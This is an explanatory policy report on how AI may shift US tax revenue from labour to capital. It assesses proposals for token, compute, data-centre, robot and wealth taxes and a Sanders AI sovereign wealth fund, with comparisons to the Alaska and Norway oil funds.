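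Some local governments have gained revenue. The Tax Foundation argues in Fortune (2026) that Loudoun County, Virginia, was able to lower residents' taxes in 2025 partly because its many data centres paid so much property tax. That money stays in the county, though the people whose work the data centres replace may live anywhere.

### Projections for the next ten years

The Congressional Budget Office already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Other projections estimate what would happen if the effect were larger.

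Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale modelled rapid growth of 3.3 per cent a year, with a falling labour share and no change in tax law. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that in this scenario federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher than otherwise, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office expects that year. If AI raised growth only slowly, revenue would hardly change.

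Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, presents a more modest estimate in which AI raises GDP by 1.9 per cent by 2035 and reduces the yearly deficit by 0.3 per cent of GDP. It also describes Yale projections, based on surveys of experts, in which favourable productivity growth reduces the deficit by 1.6 per cent of GDP. Including job losses and spending on displaced workers halves that improvement.

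The most optimistic of these ten-year projections comes from Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*. They find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit from roughly 6 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent. But they identify five effects of AI that could together cancel more than half of the gain:

- Income moves from labour to capital, which the government taxes less.
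- People who leave the workforce claim more income support.
- Faster growth raises the interest rates the government pays on its debt.
- Better medicine lets people live longer and draw pensions and health benefits for more years.
- Competition with other countries over AI leads to higher military spending.

The projection assumes about 6 million fewer workers by 2036, according to Bove (2026), *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) rejects the idea that AI will destroy the tax base, arguing that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market permanently. If that is right, the first two effects on the list would be much smaller. However, the Dutch workers who left automating firms lost earnings for years, so people can stay in the labour market and still pay less tax.

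### When income moves from labour to capital

Dynan and colleagues start from the official projection that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. They then assume that productivity, meaning output from the same amount of labour and capital, grows faster and that tax law stays the same.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
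|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | 136 |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 16% | 126 |
| Unequal gains with job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 16% | 126 |
| Capital takes all | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, from capital only | 35% | 126 |
| Same growth, with pay rising too | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 35% | 81 |

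Unequal gains reduce debt more than shared gains because richer people pay higher tax rates. The average federal rate is 25.9 per cent for the richest fifth of households and 20.6 per cent for all households.

Moving the extra income from labour to capital has the opposite effect. In the last two rows, the economy grows equally fast and the same rich households receive all the gains. Debt falls to 81 per cent of GDP, below its present level, if some of the gains are pay, but rises to 126 per cent if they all come from capital. The lower tax on capital accounts for the difference of 45 per cent of GDP.

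That difference depends on a rough estimate of the tax rate on income from AI. Dynan and colleagues use a rate of about 10 per cent for new investment that earns only the normal return. For existing assets and profits above the normal return, they combine corporate and capital gains taxes to get 28 per cent. They assume that half of the income falls into each group, which gives an average of 19 per cent. They then lower this to 15 per cent to allow for tax evasion. If AI produced mainly monopoly profits, the true rate would be higher and the loss of revenue smaller.

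Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel summarised these scenarios in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, in August 2026. They write in a heading that debt falls most when income shifts from labour to capital. This is misleading, because the scenario in which capital takes all only ties with two others, and it needs twice as much extra productivity growth to do so. They write more accurately in the text that taxing those gains at ordinary rates would push debt below its current share of GDP.

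Even the scenario in which capital receives all the extra income may be too optimistic about the budget. Dynan and colleagues estimate the tax on that income but leave out the tax lost when capital replaces existing wages. They think this loss could be small because displaced workers may be badly paid and owe little income tax. The loss would not be small for the $80,000 job, which yielded about 26 per cent of the wage in federal taxes. The estimate also omits the cost of extra benefits for people without work.

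Even in the scenario with shared gains, very little of the improvement in debt comes from revenue. After thirty years, debt is lower by 39 per cent of GDP. Of this, 30 percentage points come from slower growth in spending relative to the economy, 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP, and 7 from the net effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt.

Spending falls behind because many programmes do not grow automatically with the economy. Social Security pensions follow wages until a person retires and prices afterwards, so existing pensioners receive nothing extra when productivity rises. Higher incomes also make fewer people eligible for Medicaid. Spending that Congress sets each year, including defence, transport and education, falls from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056.

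Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending fall as far relative to GDP as projected. It has generally kept spending outside the largest benefit programmes stable relative to GDP over long periods. If it did so again, much of the projected budget improvement would disappear. The projected improvement is therefore largest when pensioners and public services receive little of the gain from AI.

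## Proposals to tax AI or give the public a share in it

In October 2026 Ramzanali listed 34 ways to tax AI, from water fees for data centres to public ownership of AI companies. Members of Congress proposed several of them during the year, but Congress has passed none. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Tokens and computing power

On 6 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced a bill to tax the use of AI. The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), went to two House committees. It would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. Each company would pay either a percentage of the market value of the tokens its models process or a percentage of its revenue from AI services, whichever is larger.

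PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, gives starting rates of 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue. Both rates rise with unemployment once the unemployment measure U-4 exceeds 5 per cent. U-4 counts the officially unemployed and people who want work but have stopped looking because they think there is none. Companies would owe some tax from a year after the bill became law, even if AI had displaced nobody.

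A company that earned $10 billion from AI services and processed tokens worth $12 billion, some of them for free users of its chatbot, would owe $300 million. That is the tax on its revenue, which is more than the $240 million tax on its tokens. The token calculation matters only for companies whose tokens are worth more than one and a half times their sales, such as a firm that uses its model mostly for its own work. According to TaxProf Blog, Casar told an interviewer that calculating the tax both ways would stop companies from escaping it by redefining a token.

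The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the Works Progress Administration that employed millions during the Depression. It would give grants to states, cities, colleges and charities to hire people for at least 30 hours a week in fields such as child care, housing and local news. The jobs would come with health insurance and paid family leave. At the starting rate, the tax would raise $3 billion on $100 billion of AI sales, enough for 37,500 jobs costing $80,000 each.

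U-4 is an imperfect trigger. It rises in every recession, so a banking crisis could raise the tax on AI companies. Most Americans who lost work to robots left the workforce, and U-4 misses many people who do, because it does not count those who retire early or stop working and claim disability benefits.

Critics say nobody can define what such taxes apply to. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the conservative American Action Forum, asked what counts as one robot and how anyone would identify one token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Casar replies that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. That is a good answer for sales of tokens, especially as his tax depends on their value rather than their number. It works less well when a company sells an AI assistant as part of a $30 office software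 subscription, because someone must decide how much of the $30 is for AI.

The bill is vaguest about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) explains in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* that a company would pay the tax if it used such a model to reduce workforce costs. An accountancy firm could avoid paying by claiming that it had installed the model to serve more clients, even if it also hired fewer graduates.

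Casar's office expects the tax to help offset the tax advantage of replacing people with machines, but at the starting rates it would offset very little. In the earlier example of an $80,000 job, federal revenue fell by about $5,000, while a 3 per cent tax on the $10,000 of AI services would raise $300. Recovering the whole loss would take a rate of about 50 per cent. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay a 10 per cent token tax, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. That rate would raise $1,000 in the example.

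A compute tax would apply one step earlier, to the computing power that AI needs. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* distinguishes a tax on owning chips and data centres from a tax on using them. A tax on ownership would cost the owner of an idle chip as much as the owner of a busy one. Albrecht opposes both taxes, as does ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also opposes them, warning of slower innovation and smaller productivity gains. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead favours a surcharge at the point of sale. Most theory supports exempting business customers from such a surcharge, but Casar's bill would not exempt them.

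### Data centres

Officials can measure a data centre's electricity use more easily than they can define a token. In August 2026 Andrea Salinas, a Democratic representative from Oregon, introduced a bill to charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. In 2026 Virginia's lawmakers approved the first American tax on data centres' electricity use but kept a sales tax exemption for the equipment inside, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

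Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centres' sales. The committee's Democratic staff set out the plan in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) and promised draft legislation for the autumn. The tax would exempt small local operators and the modest data centres that ordinary companies run for their own staff. Most operators would pay less if some of their equipment dated from before 2024.

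| Sponsor | What the tax would apply to | Rate | What it would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas | Electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public land, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Wyden | Gross receipts | A low single-digit percentage | Undecided, with priority for people harmed by AI |
| Warren | Energy | Not specified | Health care, education, a jobs guarantee, unemployment insurance |

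The last proposal comes from Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026) presents it as part of a wider overhaul of the tax system. The uses she lists for the revenue would cost far more than a tax like Salinas's could raise.

Companies that run AI models in their own data centres pay themselves nothing, so a tax on receipts needs another way to cover them. For the largest companies, Wyden's staff would estimate minimum receipts from costs. If a data centre cost $700 million a year to equip and run, and the rules added a 20 per cent profit margin, the company would owe tax on at least $840 million. At a rate of 2 per cent, that comes to $16.8 million.

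Taxing receipts also treats firms unequally because it ignores their costs. A 2 per cent tax takes a fifth of the profit of a firm that makes $10 on every $100 of sales, but a twentieth of the profit of one that makes $40.

Wyden would also stop new data centres from deducting the whole cost of their equipment at once. A July bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, would do the same for AI data centres. The Tax Foundation notes an exception for buildings with a high environmental rating. It objects to singling out one kind of investment and would rather tax the profits that result. Wyden's staff reply that the largest technology companies are spending about $700 billion on data centres this year and need no encouragement. That figure suggests that most data centres would be built without the deduction, but it is weak evidence about the least profitable ones. Scott Lincicome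 of the Cato Institute, who opposes obstructing data centres, agrees that companies would build them without subsidies.

Both Lincicome and the Tax Foundation warn that companies may build data centres abroad. Salinas's tax alone seems unlikely to cause this. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.8 million, but costs several billion dollars to build and fill with AI chips. A much heavier tax could lead companies to build abroad. Governments could address this by taxing services according to where the customer is, so that a company gains nothing by moving its servers. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve Americans, though they would tax any data centres in space.

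These taxes are less closely tied to lost jobs than their sponsors suggest in speeches. A data centre pays the same whether its computers replace call-centre workers or search for new medicines. Faivre and Cen add that an electricity meter cannot separate AI from other computing. A tax on electricity is better suited to paying for power lines and other costs that data centres impose on their neighbours.

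### Robots and layoffs

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known case for a robot tax in February 2017. He said that the government taxes the income of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, so it should tax a robot similarly for doing the same work. He wanted to slow automation a little and spend the revenue on jobs such as caring for old people and helping in schools. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same month, when it voted on rules for robotics. South Korea has come closest to a national robot tax, by reducing its automation tax credit in 2018.

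In August 2026 Gates called for taxes on both robots and AI tokens. According to Osmonbekov, he said that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and that many jobs would disappear for good. His argument has moved towards taxing something that officials could measure. A tax on a robot that replaced one welder could be based on the welder's wage, but a single AI model may do small parts of a million people's work, so there is no single wage to use.

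Ramzanali also lists taxes on employers who lay people off. The United States already has a mild version, in which states charge employers more for unemployment insurance if their former workers have claimed more benefits. A larger charge could make employers more hesitant to replace people, but also more hesitant to hire anyone they might later have to dismiss. And a new company that used AI from the start would pay nothing, while an older rival that cut its staff from 1,000 to 800 would pay for 200 layoffs despite employing far more people.

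A special charge for layoffs caused by AI would require evidence that AI caused them. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic representative from California who co-sponsors Casar's bill, has proposed making large employers report such layoffs to the Labor Department. Employers would probably report them less frankly if each one raised their taxes.

Some politicians prefer to reward firms that keep their workers. A bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give companies a tax credit worth 30 per cent of the cost of training staff to work with AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would reduce tax revenue and would not help workers who had already lost their jobs.

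### Profits, capital gains and wealth

TaxProf Blog reports that many economists would rather let businesses use as much AI as they find profitable and then tax the profits. Gordon and Patel ask what lawmakers expect an AI tax to achieve, and argue for taxing income from capital more heavily generally. They doubt that a special AI tax would raise enough to matter for the national debt. Broader taxes would also apply to a bank or a retailer that became more profitable by using AI, without anyone having to decide how much AI it used.

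Warren wants higher taxes on companies and capital gains, a stronger minimum tax on very profitable corporations and a wealth tax. Her article gives no rates, but her earlier wealth tax bills, which never passed, would have charged 2 per cent a year on household wealth above $50 million and 3 per cent above $1 billion. In an April 2026 policy paper, which Fortune (2026) quotes, OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly taxes on automated labour.

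Raising the corporate tax rate involves more money than most AI taxes. Each extra percentage point would have raised about $9 billion in the first seven months of fiscal year 2026 if profits and deductions had stayed the same.

A profits tax misses companies that make no profit. An AI developer with $10 billion in revenue and $12 billion in costs would owe nothing, whatever the rate. Casar's tax would collect $300 million from it, but would increase its loss to $2.3 billion unless it raised its prices. Opponents can fairly object that this favours established companies, which can pay the tax out of other earnings. Taxing profits instead avoids this problem but delays the revenue, since American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80 per cent of a later year's taxable profit.

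Governments could also tax the owners of these companies. Wamhoff and colleagues propose taxing large capital gains as they build up, or when the owner dies. If a founder died holding shares that had gained $1 billion, a tax at the top rate of 23.8 per cent would collect $238 million on a gain that now escapes income tax.

Annual taxes on wealth or unsold shares face a constitutional objection too. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would make a wealth tax almost unworkable because rich people are not spread evenly. Supporters argue that the rule was meant for only a few taxes, such as those on land. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies but deliberately did not rule on wealth taxes.

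### Taxes on what consumers spend

Most rich countries already tax AI when people buy it for themselves. If a British customer pays £20 a month for a chatbot, £3.33 is value-added tax (VAT), charged at 20 per cent. An advertising agency that buys the same service can normally reclaim the tax. VAT therefore taxes consumers' use of AI but not businesses', as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Officials do not have to define AI, because the tax also applies to most other goods and services.

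The United States has no federal VAT. American households spend more than $20 trillion a year, so a 5 per cent VAT on half of that would raise about $500 billion if people did not change their spending. A 3 per cent tax on AI services would raise as much only if sales reached nearly $17 trillion. VAT is regressive, so the case for using it to share the gains from AI depends on spending the revenue on benefits.

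Some governments have also introduced taxes on digital companies. France began to tax the French revenue of large digital firms at 3 per cent in 2019, and Britain began to tax search engines, social media and online marketplaces at 2 per cent in 2020. Both taxes showed that a government can tax a foreign company on sales to its residents even if the company reports little profit in that country, though neither was designed for AI. Canada passed a similar tax but dropped it in 2025 after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks. A country that taxed American AI companies in this way could expect similar pressure.

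### Public ownership

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would make large AI companies hand over half of their equity, in a single payment, to a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the public. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

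Sen. Bernie Sanders's office expects the fund to pay every American more than $1,000 a year at first, and perhaps to support health care, education and housing later (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). If a 50% stake is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI was valued at $850 billion in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Most of the estimate must therefore come from established technology companies, whose AI businesses would be hard to separate and value.

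The yearly payment depends heavily on the size of the stake and on share prices. The table is based on an assumed population of 340 million and an assumed payout of 5 per cent of the fund's value.

| What the public fund holds | Value | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $1,029 |
| The same shares after prices fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $515 |
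| 5 per cent of companies worth $14 trillion | $700 billion | $103 |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $6 |

Sanders's office says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still lose half its value in the second row, and everyone's payment would shrink with it. The fund would also need cash to pay people. Companies that are losing money do not normally pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell some shares every year.

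The government can collect a tax in shares even from companies that have no profits, because they don't need cash to pay it. But such a tax can discourage investment. An unexpected tax cannot discourage investment that has already happened, but *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, shows that new companies would also have to pay once they grew large enough. The owners of a company with $199 million in AI receipts would lose half the company if those receipts rose by $2 million. Some would stop expanding the company, split it or sell it to a foreign buyer before that point. A tax that rose gradually with size would weaken the incentive to do so.

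Sanders wants the public to both control AI companies and profit from them. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. For example, the fund might lose billions of dollars if regulators delayed an unsafe model. Sanders would answer that private owners have the same financial interest and no duty to the public. Opponents would also challenge the bill in court as an unlawful direct tax or a seizure of property without compensation.

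The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed a tax on generative AI companies that would give the public shares in them, which they discuss in an interview on the tax policy podcast Tax Notes Talk. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a similar scheme called the American Equity Fund. It would have taxed large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares, taxed land as well, and distributed the proceeds to citizens.

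OpenAI's April 2026 paper revived the idea as a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to pay for (The Next Web, 2026). In July, Moon (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a 5 per cent government stake in each leading AI company, a tenth of what Sanders wants. The smaller stake would give the public a small income, but also give the government a reason to want high AI share prices.

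Trump also showed interest in public stakes in AI companies in June 2026. His administration had already taken stakes in other technology companies, but Stan reports that no legal mechanism exists for a wider plan. Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, though DeHaven points out that only Congress can create one.

Anthropic would choose policies according to how bad unemployment becomes, so AI companies would have to contribute little until the damage is severe. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritises more generous unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10 per cent. If it rises to unprecedented levels, the company expects that governments will need new taxes and perhaps a basic income or public shareholdings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a tax on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a basic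 income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

Companies can also volunteer to share their profits. In 2020 researchers at the University of Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away part of any profits that exceed a set share of the world's output. Companies would owe nothing until their profits passed that threshold, so the promise is easy to sign but would raise no money in the meantime. Companies may also revise such promises when they become expensive. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and said that anything more would go to its non-profit parent. It abandoned the limit when it restructured in 2025.

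### What Alaska and Norway did with oil

Supporters of public ownership often point to Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of the royalties from oil and other minerals to go into a permanent fund, which invests mostly in shares, bonds and property. According to the summary of Sanders's bill, the fund is worth over $89 billion and the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

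Alaska's fund holds about $120,000 for each Alaskan. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 for each American, yet it would pay a similar dividend, because Alaska uses most of what it withdraws to run public services. Alaska has no state income tax, so its politicians argue every year about how to divide the money between services and dividends. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, more than three times the 2025 payment. A payment that is the same for everyone and varies so much from year to year is a useful bonus, but it cannot replace unemployment insurance for somebody who has lost an $80,000 salary.

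Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, owns part of many oil fields directly, and saves the revenue in a fund worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation. This money goes into the general budget, which pays for pensions, hospitals and other public spending, rather than to citizens as a dividend. The 3 per cent rule spreads the effect of a sudden rise or fall in oil prices over many years.

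Norway's experience shows that a very high tax doesn't have to drive an industry away if the government also shares the costs. Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct their investments immediately under the main part of the tax, and the government refunds them for losses, so the tax works much like a cash-flow tax.

DeHaven objects that these governments already owned or controlled the oil. Sanders and Warren argue that the public also has a claim on AI, because developers trained it on millions of people's work and relied on publicly funded research. Their argument may justify a tax, but it does not make the public the legal owner of a company's shares. AI developers can also move researchers and computers to another country, whereas an oil field cannot be moved.

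The funds invest very differently from the one Sanders proposes. Norway invests the income from a single risky industry in thousands of foreign companies, and holds at most 10 per cent of the votes in any of them. Sanders's fund would put all its money in one industry. If AI shares collapsed, Norway would lose part of its savings, while Sanders's fund could lose most of its value. Gradually selling AI shares and buying others would reduce that risk, but the commission would then lose the votes Sanders wants it to have.

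### AI taxes or general taxes for social insurance?

The AI taxes proposed today would raise far too little to support the main social insurance programmes. At Casar's 3 per cent rate, AI sales would have to reach about $3.6 trillion to raise even a tenth of what payroll taxes brought in during the first seven months of fiscal year 2026. The tax could pay for a jobs programme or retraining, but pensions and health care would still depend on taxes with a much broader base.

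Revenue that depends on one industry can also fall when people need it most, as happened when the fund for coal miners' pensions and health care ran short. If AI sales dropped from $100 billion to $60 billion in a crash, revenue from a 3 per cent tax would fall from $3 billion to $1.8 billion. Casar proposes raising the rate when unemployment rises. In this example, a 5 per cent rate would restore the $3 billion, but it would do so by taxing struggling companies more. A reserve or ordinary federal borrowing could cover the gap without raising taxes in a slump.

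General taxation makes it easier to help people whatever the cause of their job loss. An unemployed clerk would not have to show that AI had replaced her, and the government would not have to cut her benefits because an AI company had a bad year. But if Congress relied on payroll taxes or a VAT, much of the money would come from workers themselves, as it did in the post-war welfare states. Higher taxes on profits and capital gains would put more of the cost on people who own successful companies, including AI companies.

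Supporters of special taxes can reply that Congress has had decades to tax capital more heavily and has mostly done the reverse. An AI tax whose revenue goes to a popular use may be easier to pass. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax laws through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Lawmakers cannot use reconciliation to change Social Security, so they could create an AI tax this way but not redesign the pensions that payroll taxes fund. But an earmarked tax can mislead voters, because Congress may cut a programme's general funding when the AI revenue arrives.

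An AI tax would also lack the political protection that Roosevelt expected from payroll contributions, since a laid-off clerk would have no record of paying into a token tax. Payments from a public fund might instead make people feel entitled to them. Alaskans strongly defend their dividend, but their politicians have still cut it.

### What voters say

Two polls cited by Ramzanali suggest that new taxes on AI are popular. In a June 2026 survey for Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group, 69 per cent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers. In an October survey for a group called Project 270, conducted by the Democratic polling firm Impact Research and others, 64 per cent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

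The wording of the first question probably raised support for the tax. It mentioned an unpopular kind of employer and a sympathetic use for the money. It also described a tax on companies that replace workers, which is different from Casar's tax on AI sales or Salinas's tax on electricity. A shop that used AI to answer customers' questions and dismissed nobody would not fit the poll's description, but it might pay more for its software under Casar's bill. Support could be lower if a question mentioned higher prices for businesses like this one, or asked people to choose between an AI tax and higher taxes on all large companies.
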